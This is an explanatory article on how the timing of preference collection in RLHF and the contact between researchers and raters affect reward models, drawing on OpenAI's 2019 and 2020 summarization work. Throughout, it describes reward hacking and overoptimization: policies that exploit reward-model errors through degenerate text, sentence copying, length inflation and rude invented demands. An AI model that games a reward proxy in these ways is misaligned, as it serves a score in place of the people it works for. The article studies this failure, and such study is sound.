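# Online and Offline Preference Data Collection, and Close Contact Between Researchers and Raters

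## What are online, batched and offline preference collection?

Preference data collection means asking people which of two or more language model outputs is best, so that developers can train the model to produce outputs like the ones people choose. A language model is a program that generates text, and it first learns by imitating a very large amount of human writing, both good and bad. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then teaches it to tell the good from the bad. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF in three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and train a second model to predict them, then optimize the first model against the second model's predictions. Preference training is now one of three stages that follow the initial imitation, along with training on examples of good answers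 and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

The people who give the judgments are called raters here, though many papers call them labelers, annotators or crowdworkers. Each judgment is called a comparison. Researchers have to decide whether to collect comparisons once, in repeated batches, or continuously as the model changes, and how closely to work with the raters. The AI company OpenAI made these decisions very differently in two text summarization projects, one in 2019 and one in 2020.

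### One round of training

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models on Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips for his first date, which is tomorrow. He will pick her up and they will cycle for half an hour to the beach, but he has no plan after that. One model's summary mentions the date with someone he met a few days ago, the beach, and his question about what to bring and do. Another model's summary adds that this is his first date, that they are cycling, and that he is nervous and excited. Both summaries are accurate. A rater reads the post and picks the summary that would better convey it to someone who never sees it. Suppose the rater picks the second.

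Raters choose between summaries because scoring them from 1 to 10 worked badly. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried such scores in the first OpenAI project, reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and found that two good raters often used the scale differently. The scores also drifted during training as raters adjusted to the changing outputs.

The rater's choice then goes to a reward model, a model that takes a post and a summary and returns a single number, higher for summaries that raters are likely to prefer. For each comparison, training reduces this loss:

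loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Here r is the reward model's score, log is the natural logarithm, and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d) turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the cycling summary 1.2 and the plainer one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the rater picks the cycling summary is σ(0.8), or about 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17, and training would adjust the scores much more strongly towards the rater's choice. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to both would not change it. Stiennon and colleagues therefore set the zero point by convention, so that the human-written summaries in their dataset score 0 on average.

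In the last step, the policy (the language model being trained) generates summaries, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring summaries more likely. The reward model is used in place of raters because no team of raters could judge the million summaries generated in each main training run of the 2020 project. The whole released dataset holds 64,832 human comparisons.

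It is an imperfect stand-in, however, and a policy that chases its score without restraint will find outputs that score well and read terribly. Both OpenAI projects therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

In this formula, x is the post and y is the summary. π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives the summary, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability under the supervised baseline, a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the baseline, so the second term is called the KL penalty. The coefficient β sets the penalty's strength. The 2019 project generally measured the distance from its own starting model instead of from a supervised baseline.

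Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05 for their main models. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the baseline to write a given summary, the logarithm of that ratio is about 3 and the penalty is 0.15. Their larger finished policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, had a KL divergence of 14 from its baseline, so its average penalty was 0.7. That is substantial, because a score difference of 0.7 between two summaries predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring one about two times in three.

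Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty term. It keeps the policy trying varied outputs instead of settling on a single pattern, and it keeps those outputs close to the kind the reward model saw in training. When Ziegler and colleagues left the penalty out of a run that rewarded cheerful prose, the policy produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly". Too weak a penalty also harms the outputs. OpenAI's post on the 2020 project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, includes a summary by a policy that had optimized too hard. The summary is of a 28-year-old's question about taking up gymnastics, and it begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees". This is overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while people judge the outputs to be worse.

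### Three ways to time the collection

The KL penalty slows the policy's movement away from the outputs that raters judged, but does not stop it. The gap between the outputs a reward model learned from and those it later scores is called distribution shift. Developers can reduce this gap by collecting more ratings as the policy changes, and online, batched and offline collection differ in how often they do so.

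In fully online collection, raters judge outputs of the policy while it trains, and the reward model is updated during the run. Ziegler and colleagues tied the two processes together with a schedule. Before the policy wrote its n-th summary, the system had to hold at least

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n/T)²)

labels, where N₀ is the number gathered before training, N the final total, and T the length of the run, two million summaries. The curve is steep at first: by the halfway point the system needed three quarters of the labels that were to come during training. If the raters fell behind, training paused. The software kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for them at any time, and it retrained the reward model 19 times after the first training.

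Online collection requires raters to be available for as long as the run lasts and to answer quickly. OpenAI's 2019 post on the first project, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, gives the usual delay between generating a sample and getting its label as about 30 minutes. Label collection, reward-model training and policy training have to run as one system, so a fault in any part stops the rest. A careless rater's answers can also reach the reward model before anyone has checked them.

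Batched collection separates labeling, reward model training and policy training into successive steps. Raters compare a large set of outputs, the researchers train a reward model on the answers, and then they train the policy with the reward model frozen. The next set of comparisons includes outputs of the new policy, and the cycle repeats. Ziegler and colleagues proposed this at the end of their paper as the "right middle ground" between offline and online collection. Each label can take much longer to arrive, which leaves time for checking, and engineers can repair one component without running the others. Because human comparisons are expensive and therefore few, retraining the reward model from scratch on everything gathered so far takes little compute. The drawback is that, within a batch, the policy trains against a reward model that was not trained on any of the policy's latest outputs.

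With a fixed dataset, raters finish all their work before training begins. The software is simple, and training never has to wait for raters. Other groups can reuse the same comparisons years later to train newer models. But if the policy develops a new bad behavior that the reward model scores highly, no rater will see it during training.

### What "offline" and "online" refer to

The field uses "online" and "offline" inconsistently. "Offline" has had at least three meanings, two of which came from the same group of OpenAI researchers within a year.

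In Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 work, offline collection meant that raters judged only the starting model's outputs. Raters gave every label before policy training began (N = N₀ in the paper's schedule). The researchers ran this as a comparison for their online system.

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they had moved "entirely to the offline setting", by which they meant alternating between sending large batches of comparisons to raters and retraining the models on all the data collected so far. The 2019 paper had called this procedure batched and placed it between offline and online. Elsewhere the 2020 paper calls it "the batch setting", which is clearer. The procedure was not offline in the 2019 sense, since the comparisons used to train the final reward models include more than 8,000 in which both summaries came from a policy already trained by reinforcement learning against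 an earlier reward model.

Most current papers use "offline" in a third way. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls preference data offline when developers collect it before training and keep it fixed throughout. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) makes the same distinction, with offline RLHF limited to a pre-collected dataset and online RLHF able to gather more preferences during training. By that definition, OpenAI's 2020 project was online, even though OpenAI described it as a move to the offline setting.

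This is probably why people often misremember the 2020 change as a move towards online collection. OpenAI stopped continuous labeling but kept showing raters the outputs of newer policies, in larger and less frequent batches.

"Online" also has a second meaning, which need not involve raters. Guo and colleagues call learning online when the current policy generates the outputs and a person, a reward model or another language model judges them immediately. By this definition, the reinforcement learning step of RLHF is always online, even if the reward model is frozen and the last human label is a year old. Guo and colleagues use a separate term, on-policy, to describe which model generated the outputs. For preference collection, on-policy data are comparisons between outputs of the model being trained or a very recent version of it. A fresh batch is on-policy when it arrives and becomes less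 so as the policy trains.

The table applies four tests for "offline" to three pieces of work. In the third, Guo and colleagues trained a model directly on comparisons of Reddit summaries that OpenAI had released in 2020, without using a reward model.

| Is it "offline" in the sense that… | OpenAI's 2019 comparison run | OpenAI's 2020 project | 2024 run on OpenAI's 2020 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| raters judged only the starting model's outputs? | Yes | No | No |
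| raters worked in large, repeated batches between rounds of training? | No | Yes | No |
| the comparisons stayed fixed throughout training? | Yes | No | Yes |
| the policy got no scores on its own new outputs? | No | No | Yes |

No two columns match, even though the last two rest on the same human judgments. OpenAI collected new comparisons as its own policies changed, but those comparisons became a fixed dataset once someone else trained on them. Whether data is offline in the current sense depends on how a particular training run uses it, so it can't be determined from a label on the dataset.

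### Timing and contact are separate choices

The timing of collection doesn't determine how well researchers know their raters. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues sent their questions through the software interface of Scale AI, a data-labeling company, and explained what they wanted with written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. In 2020, according to OpenAI, the team hired about 80 contractors, answered their questions in a shared chat room and held one-on-one video calls with them. A team could also send large batches to strangers through an interface, or sit beside a few raters while they judge a live model. A fixed dataset can come from raters whom the researchers trained for months or from people they never spoke to.

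In practice the two choices affect each other. Batched collection gives researchers and raters plenty of time to discuss a difficult comparison before the answer goes into training, while a half-hour turnaround leaves little. Slower collection may therefore have helped in 2020 mainly because it allowed closer contact, and not because batches are better in themselves.

Between its 2019 and 2020 summarization work, OpenAI changed both the timing of preference collection and the contact between researchers and raters. It also moved to much larger models and altered parts of the training algorithm. The 2019 summarizers had mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the researchers thought less of the results than the raters did. The 2020 summarizers were clearly better, but because so much changed at once, it is unclear whether the improvement came from the timing, the contact, or mostly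 something else.

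## Why should raters judge the current model's outputs?

A reward model is reliable only on outputs similar to those it was trained on, and training the policy shifts its outputs away from those. The reward model's errors on familiar kinds of output are usually small because its training corrected them. The comparisons it learned from give little guidance on unfamiliar kinds, so it scores some of those outputs too low and others too high.

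When the reward model scores some kind of output too low, the policy produces less of it and loses whatever it was worth, but when the score is too high, the policy produces more and more of it. Reinforcement learning therefore works as a search for the reward model's overestimates, and it finds more of them the longer it runs.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better among the outputs that raters compared, the reward model can learn to reward length itself. The policy then keeps lengthening its answers after the extra words have stopped helping. The researchers had seen policies write very long answers this way when people would have preferred short ones. They distinguish this failure from ordinary noise in the scores, which under their assumptions makes true quality rise more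 slowly than the score but never makes it fall. They attribute the fall in quality mainly to outputs outside the range of the training comparisons.

### A worked example

As a made-up example, suppose a summarization model ends one summary in a thousand with a plea for help that the original post never made. Raters compare 10,000 random pairs of its summaries. The chance that exactly one summary in a pair has the plea is 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.2%, so only about 20 of the comparisons include one summary with the plea and one without.

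Those 20 comparisons are the only direct evidence of whether raters mind the plea, and they are weak evidence because the two summaries in each comparison also differ in other ways. A reward model could get all 20 wrong and its average loss would barely change. Thousands of other comparisons may show that raters like summaries that include the poster's question, so the reward model could easily learn that any request at the end of a summary is good.

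The researchers then train the policy against this reward model until 80% of its summaries end with the plea, and pay for 500 more comparisons. If both summaries in each pair come from the trained policy, the chance that exactly one has the plea is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, which gives about 160 useful comparisons. If each new summary is paired with an old one from the starting model, the chance is about 80%, which gives about 400.

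| Where the two summaries come from | Comparisons collected | Comparisons of plea against no plea | Comparisons collected per useful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the starting model | 10,000 | About 20 | 500 |
| Both from the trained policy | 500 | About 160 | 3 |
| One from each | 500 | About 400 | 1.25 |

Raters would have to make 200,000 comparisons to get 400 useful ones from the starting model alone. Fresh outputs help because training has made the flaw common. Mixing in older outputs can help even more, because raters can then compare summaries that have the flaw with summaries that don't. In OpenAI's 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues mixed sources in this way, drawing the summaries for each post from the current policy, the initial policy, the human-written references and various baselines.

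### Early evidence that the problem is real

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested what happens when feedback stops early. The researchers trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using a reward model that learned from comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. The comparisons normally arrived throughout training, but in one variant the researchers gathered them all at the beginning. A program made every comparison in this test using the task's true reward, so human error can't explain the results. Each robot task used 700 comparisons, and each game used 5,500.

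The variant performed poorly because its reward model had seen only early clips. As the agent improved, it met new situations, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback has to be "intertwined with RL learning". Their standard schedule still put most of the labeling early. Once training had run for twice as long, the labeling rate fell by about half.

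The agents in the 2017 experiment started from random behavior, so the first clips showed almost no competent play. A language model can already write a passable summary before preference training starts, and its early outputs are much more like its later ones. The 2017 result is good evidence for the mechanism, but the effect is probably smaller for language models. In its 2019 project, OpenAI made a similar comparison with text.

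In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used human raters to measure overoptimization in summaries. They trained a range of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and raters compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under stronger optimization, the reward model predicted that raters would like the summaries more, but raters liked them less. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference.

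The paper's samples of extreme optimization come from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 from the supervised baseline, compared with 14 for the larger finished policy. The overoptimized summary of the gymnastics question ends with a rude demand to change some "policy", though the post mentions no policy. According to OpenAI, the best summaries in the test had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of human-written summaries. Few human-written summaries score higher, so the reward model probably had little to learn from in the range where it failed.

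The 2020 project also showed that a quality measure can stop working when the outputs change. ROUGE is an automatic metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. On pairs of summaries from the supervised baseline, it agreed with raters about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On pairs from the policies trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%. The reward models, trained partly on outputs from earlier trained policies, still agreed with raters 62% of the time.

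### Later measurements

Collecting enough human ratings to map overoptimization in detail is too expensive, so most later studies replace the raters with a "gold" reward model, usually a larger model whose scores are treated as the truth. Researchers use it to label comparisons, train smaller reward models on those labels, optimize against the smaller models, and measure how the gold score changes.

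Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and trained most of their smaller reward models on 90,000 comparisons. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this formula:

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The gold score rises until d = e^(a/b − 1), then falls. With a smaller b, the policy can move further before the score drops.

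Gao and colleagues used the formula to estimate the value of fresh comparisons. Suppose researchers divide the total distance d into k equal rounds and retrain the reward model before each one. The final gold score is then b × d × log k higher than with one round. Four rounds add about 1.4 × b × d, and doubling that gain would take sixteen rounds. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, but they did not test either assumption. The gain also leaves a unchanged, so fresh comparisons would not fix the part of the problem that comes from noise.

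Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The first-round policy improved for a while, but its gold score collapsed below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, every way of combining the comparisons kept the score positive even at high divergence, provided the policy restarted from the supervised baseline each round. This was true even when the reward model learned only from the newest comparisons, and so had no more data than in the first round. The improvement therefore probably came from fresher data.

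Wolf and colleagues got the best results by pooling the comparisons from all four rounds, but that pool was four times the size of a single round. When they cut a mixture of old and new comparisons down to the size of one round, it did only slightly better than the newest batch alone. Most of the benefit of keeping old comparisons therefore came from having more data. They mixed whole comparisons from different rounds and did not pair new outputs with old ones, so their experiment does not test the pairing in the worked example. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four rounds under every design. Their models were very small, with 410 million parameters in the policy and 70 or 160 million in the reward models.

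Overoptimization also occurs without a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods train the policy directly on comparisons, raising the probability of preferred outputs relative to rejected ones. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that Gao and colleagues' formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

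A larger fixed dataset also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, sampled all their outputs from the starting model and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled the comparisons. The best gold score they could reach with M comparisons grew in line with the square root of log M, which is only about 40% larger at 300,000 comparisons than at 600. The pattern held when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

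Their theory also indicates how far a policy can safely move. The KL divergence should grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so increasing from 10,000 comparisons to a million justifies only about 1.5 times as much divergence. But the proof assumes that researchers choose the pairs before learning anything about which outputs are good, whereas repeated collection lets them use earlier results to choose later pairs. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection and tests with human raters to future work.

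### When does a fixed dataset suffice?

The starting model's 10,000 comparisons lacked what reinforcement learning theory calls *coverage*, the extent to which a dataset contains the outputs that a policy will produce. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists limited coverage among the basic difficulties of learning from fixed data, along with the mismatch between the data and the policy that training is meant to find.

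Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure coverage with a ratio:

C = max π(y|x) / μ(y|x)

The numerator is the probability that the policy gives output y for prompt x, and the denominator is the probability of that output in the process that generated the dataset. The maximum is over all prompts and outputs. If we treat all summaries with the plea as one output, the ratio in the worked example is 80% divided by 0.1%, or 800. When C is small, the data contain plenty of whatever the policy produces, but when C is large, the policy may mostly produce outputs that the data barely include.

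Song and colleagues prove that the coverage a fixed dataset needs depends on the training method. DPO needs *global* coverage, meaning C must be reasonably small for every possible policy. This is a very strong condition, since the dataset's source must give every possible text a non-negligible probability. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs only *local* coverage, meaning a small C for policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting model. The difference arises because reinforcement learning samples the policy's current outputs and can measure how far they have moved from the starting model's. DPO uses only the outputs in the dataset, so it can raise the probability of a text absent from the data without any penalty.

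Both methods in this proof use a fixed set of human comparisons, so the result shows that sampling new outputs during training helps even if no rater sees them. It also shows that a fixed dataset is enough when the policy stays close to the starting model and every kind of output it could reach within that distance is already reasonably common in the data. A limit on the KL divergence does not guarantee the second condition, because KL is an average and can stay modest while one kind of output becomes far more likely. In the worked example, a KL divergence of about 5 is enough for the 800-fold increase.

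*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how coverage changes when raters keep comparing the latest policy's outputs. If the first batch is large enough, training on it moves the policy closer to the best one. The improved policy's outputs then cover the best policy better, so the second batch is more informative than the first, and so on. In the paper's mathematical model, a learner that only sees the starting model's outputs needs about C/ε² comparisons to get within an error of ε, while one that samples from its latest policy needs about C × log(1/ε). For an error of 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 × C comparisons versus fewer than 5 × C.

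The real advantage is likely to be much smaller than this. The proof assumes a simple class of policies, raters whose choices follow the assumed formula exactly, and a first batch that already has about C comparisons, so poor coverage at the start requires a large first batch even when later data is fresh. Kim and colleagues also describe an alternative to sampling from the latest policy, in which they compute in advance which outputs would be most informative to compare. They show that two rounds are then enough, however poor the starting model's coverage. In theory, careful selection of outputs can therefore replace some of the repeated collection.

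### Other protections, and the risk of too little variety

A KL penalty reduces the need for fresh comparisons, but a moderate one would not have prevented the problem in the worked example. The policy that best balances score and penalty multiplies the odds of any kind of output by e^(Δ/β), where β is the penalty's strength and Δ is the extra score that kind of output gets. With β = 0.05, the strength OpenAI used in 2020, an extra score of about 0.41 raises the share of summaries with the plea from 0.1% to 80%. A reward model gives the plea that much extra score if it predicts that raters will choose a summary with the plea over an otherwise equal one 60% of the time. With only 20 relevant comparisons, an error of that size is plausible.

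Gao and colleagues also found that the penalty works much like stopping training early. When they varied its strength, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and a stronger penalty just made the policy stop moving sooner. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds generally, a penalty can prevent damage, but making a longer run worthwhile requires a better reward model.

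Making a reward model larger can improve it. In the 2020 project, doubling the size of the reward model raised its accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.8%, while doubling the number of comparisons raised it by about 1.1%. Gao and colleagues found that policies could also be optimized further against larger reward models before the gold score fell. A larger policy did not make overoptimization worse. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. But Gao and colleagues tried only those two sizes, and neither policy could deliberately manipulate a reward model.

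Fresh outputs also have a weakness if they all come from one trained policy, because raters can't reject a habit that both summaries in a pair share. Suppose the plea in the worked example spreads to 99% of new summaries. Then in 500 pairs of new summaries, only about 10 pairs have one summary with the plea and one without it. If each pair instead has one new summary and one old one, about 495 of the 500 do.

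Training itself can also reduce variety. In one version of their experiment, Wolf and colleagues started each round from the previous round's policy instead of the supervised baseline. The outputs became less varied, the policy did not recover from its early overoptimization, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the baseline each round was the most reliable choice, although it limited how far the policy could improve. Kim and colleagues add that repeatedly training on a single AI annotator's judgments can make a model degenerate.

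*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that a poor choice of pairs can stall learning almost completely. In its example, there are three possible outputs, one worth 1 and two worth 0, and an algorithm takes both outputs in each pair from its current policy. If it starts with the two worthless outputs, it keeps comparing them and learns nothing about the good one. With a probability of at least 16%, this continues for a number of rounds that grows exponentially as the KL penalty gets weaker.

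Always comparing new outputs with the starting model's can fail too. Once the policy is much better than the starting model, its output nearly always wins, so raters' answers add little information. To avoid this, Li and Yan pair each output of the current policy with one from the policy just before it.

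## What went wrong with OpenAI's online collection in 2019?

The researchers on OpenAI's 2019 project initially believed that online collection would be crucial. Three of them, Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, had also worked on the 2017 experiments with simulated robots and Atari games. In those experiments, Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback during training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. But the 2017 raters only had to read a task description of a sentence or two and compare pairs of very short clips, taking three to five seconds over each answer. In 2019, a rater had to read up to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a Reddit post or news article and four summaries of up to 75 tokens each, which is up to around 600 words for a single answer.

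### The experiment

Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, with 774 million parameters. The model wrote four outputs for each text, and a rater at Scale AI picked the best. Showing four outputs at once gets more information from each reading of the source. The reward model's loss extends the pairwise formula to four options:

loss = −log [e^(r_chosen) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃) + e^(r₄))]

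The fraction is the predicted probability of the rater's choice. Suppose the reward model scores four summaries 1.2, 0.4, 0 and 0, and the rater picks the first. The predicted probability is 49%, and the loss is 0.72. If all four scores were equal, the probability would be 25% and the loss 1.39.

OpenAI used four tasks. In the two style tasks, the model continued a passage from a book by a sentence or so, and raters picked the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other. In the two summarization tasks, the model summarized Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset (internet slang for "too long; didn't read") or news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The main style models used 5,000 labels, and the main summarization models used 60,000.

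The online runs followed the schedule that tied labels to training. The system retrained the reward model 19 times per run, at intervals spaced evenly by the number of labels. Because the schedule required most labels early, about three quarters of the retrainings fell in the first half of a run. Each retraining started from the original GPT-2 and made one pass through all the labels collected so far, so a mistaken standard in the early labels stayed in the data until the end.

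The system also sent raters a constant rate of questions that mixed two outputs from the original GPT-2 with two from the current policy, to track how often raters preferred the policy's outputs. It sent 5% of all questions to five different people to measure how consistent raters were.

The researchers first tested the method with a program in place of human raters. The program always picked the continuation that a sentiment classifier, trained on Amazon reviews, scored highest. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, a small version of GPT-2 did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's scores. The method could therefore learn a standard from comparisons, at least when the choices were perfectly consistent.

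### Style needed few labels and no fresh ones

The style tasks went well. Raters preferred the model trained on 5,000 offline labels to the original GPT-2 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for description. In one test passage, three people walk up to a police station counter. The original model has someone ask whether he can help them, while one of the trained model's continuations has the constable stand up and smile, pleased to see them.

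Online collection made no difference on the sentiment and description tasks. The offline model won 50% of comparisons on sentiment and 48% on description against a model trained on the same number of online labels. Raising the number of offline labels to 20,000 barely helped.

Ziegler and colleagues suggest that training for style needs little data because a model like GPT-2 has already learned to recognize sentiment and needs only a few labeled examples to use that ability. Coverage probably helped too, because GPT-2 must have written some cheerful sentences before any preference training, so raters could compare cheerful and gloomy continuations from the start.

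### Summaries that copied

The summarization results were much stranger. For each pair of models, three raters picked the better summary of each of 1,024 posts or articles, and the majority decided. The table gives the percentage won by the main online model, which used 60,000 labels.

| Online model compared with… | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| the original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained only on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
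| an offline model with 60,000 labels | 64% | 65% |
| an online model with 30,000 labels | 40% | 62% |
| an online model with 15,000 labels | 79% | 47% |
| the first three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |
| human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |

The paper's introduction gives the win rate over the offline model on Reddit posts as 71%, not the 64% in the table, and does not explain the difference. The table is the safer source because the paper describes exactly how the researchers obtained its figures.

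The last two rows worried the researchers. A model with 774 million parameters had apparently beaten human writers almost every time on Reddit posts, yet it lost to a method that copies the first three sentences. In its post on the project, OpenAI disagreed with the raters and said the human-written summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better.

The model had learned to copy whole sentences from the source. It did this 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, compared with about 1% and 3% for the human-written summaries. It copied selectively. Its summaries began with the first three words of a Reddit post 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". However, the original GPT-2 also skipped these openings, so this isn't evidence that the reward model had learned anything beyond to reward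 copying.

One Reddit post reviews a television series, and its writer enjoyed the early seasons but hated the seventh. The human-written summary gives a short verdict on each part of the show. The model copied four sentences from near the start of the post, all about enjoying the early seasons. Those sentences are faithful to the post, but someone reading only them wouldn't learn that the writer hated the seventh season.

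In other cases, preferring the copy is understandable. Reddit posters wrote the human summaries themselves, and some were joking. One long post about a musician ends with the summary "Emma music gud yes very love magic". From the model's copied sentences, a reader at least learns that the writer is also a musician and finds this artist's songs deeply moving.

### Why did raters choose the copies?

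Under the instructions, a summary was good if it was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. It was bad if it included information that was not in the text, but the instructions did not mention copying.

Copying is the easiest way to satisfy these instructions. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset themselves, and the online model was accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles. The original GPT-2 was accurate on only 6 of each. The version trained only on human-written summaries was accurate on 8 Reddit posts and 19 articles, since it often swapped names or combined sentences in ways that made them false. Raters comparing these models' outputs therefore had good reason to choose copied summaries. GPT-2 already copied occasionally, its copies were accurate, and training reinforced them. A model that learned from human-written summaries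 before learning from raters copied far less, at 6% on Reddit posts and 30% on news articles.

Raters also preferred copies to human-written summaries that the researchers considered accurate, so accuracy does not explain all of their choices. Ziegler and colleagues attribute this preference to speed, because a rater has to understand the post to judge a paraphrase but can spot a copied sentence in moments. OpenAI described the shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it". The main evidence for the shortcut is the pattern of choices, which would look much the same if some raters valued a safe summary over an elegant one.

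Later evidence supports the raters' judgments on news articles. In the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues' carefully trained raters also preferred the first three sentences of an article to its human-written summary. The researchers reviewed 143 of the comparisons. In 20 of them, the copied sentences scored at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. Of those 20 human-written summaries, 13 left out a key point, often because the writer assumed that readers had seen the headline, and 10 added information that was not in the article. The copied text was about 50% longer, but it still scored slightly higher, 5.68 to 5.54, after the researchers adjusted for length. They concluded that the raters' judgments were reasonable.

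The 2019 diagnosis is better supported for Reddit posts, where the 2020 raters gave simple copying low scores. Even this comparison is inexact, because the 2020 project kept only posts whose human-written summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens, which would have removed the joke about Emma's music.

### Noise or a different standard?

Disagreement between raters and researchers could just mean that some raters were careless. To check, Ziegler and colleagues took 100 of the questions that five raters had answered and had two researchers answer each one too. They did this for sentiment and for Reddit summaries. The table shows how often two people picked the same one of the four outputs.

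| Who made the choices | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two people guessing at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two raters | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| A rater and a researcher | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two researchers | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

The paper's main text says researchers and raters agreed 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on Reddit summaries. In the table, those figures are for agreement between two raters, so they appear to come from the wrong row.

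On Reddit summaries, raters agreed with each other 46% of the time but with the researchers only 38% of the time. Carelessness alone would produce the reverse, because two careless raters make more random choices between them than one careless rater and one careful researcher. Suppose a rater applies the researchers' standard with probability s and otherwise guesses. Two raters then agree with probability 0.25 + 0.36s², and a rater and a researcher agree with probability 0.25 + 0.36s, where 0.25 is chance agreement and 0.36 is how far the researchers' agreement with each other exceeds it. The 46% agreement between raters implies that s is about 0.76, so raters should have agreed with researchers about 53% of the time, rather than 38%.

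The same calculation for sentiment predicts 47% agreement between raters and researchers, close to the observed 44%. Raters judging sentiment seem to have applied the researchers' standard with random errors, while those judging summaries seem to have shared a different standard. Collecting more labels averages out random errors, but if the raters share a different standard, the reward model just learns that standard more precisely.

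The sample was small, and the gap between 46% and 38% is not large compared with the errors. The questions also used only the original GPT-2's outputs, and fewer than 4% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries were copies, so most questions probably included no copied sentence. The table is therefore decent evidence that the raters and researchers had different standards, but weak evidence that they differed about copying. They may have disagreed about other things, such as how much detail a summary needs.

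### How fast labeling hid the problem

Scale handled quality control. It taught the task to a small group of trusted raters, who labeled many outputs from the original GPT-2. When several of them agreed on a question, Scale made it a test question. It mixed these tests in with the real questions and removed freelancers who did badly on them. Sometimes it also checked answers against a small number of labels from the researchers.

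Online collection weakened this process because the test questions always showed the original model's outputs, while the real questions showed outputs from the changing policy. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that the two became distinguishable during training, so a freelancer could in principle have answered the tests carefully and rushed the rest. The tests also mostly measured agreement with other raters. If the trusted raters already had a different standard from the researchers, the tests would have favored freelancers who shared the raters' standard.

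Online labels usually came back in about half an hour, which left little time to catch problems. The researchers often discovered drops in quality only after a run had finished. They say they failed to notice and penalize the preference for copying because online collection made quality control harder.

Speed can't fully explain the problem, because even honest raters with unlimited time would have had the same instructions, which rewarded accuracy and did not mention copying.

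Ziegler and colleagues also complained that the combined system was slow to develop and hard to improve one part at a time. They often had to switch briefly to offline work, such as training a reward model on its own, to find a fault.

### The bug that raters couldn't stop

Because of a bug, a model that the researchers meant to train for positive sentiment learned to produce only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the problem after it had finished.

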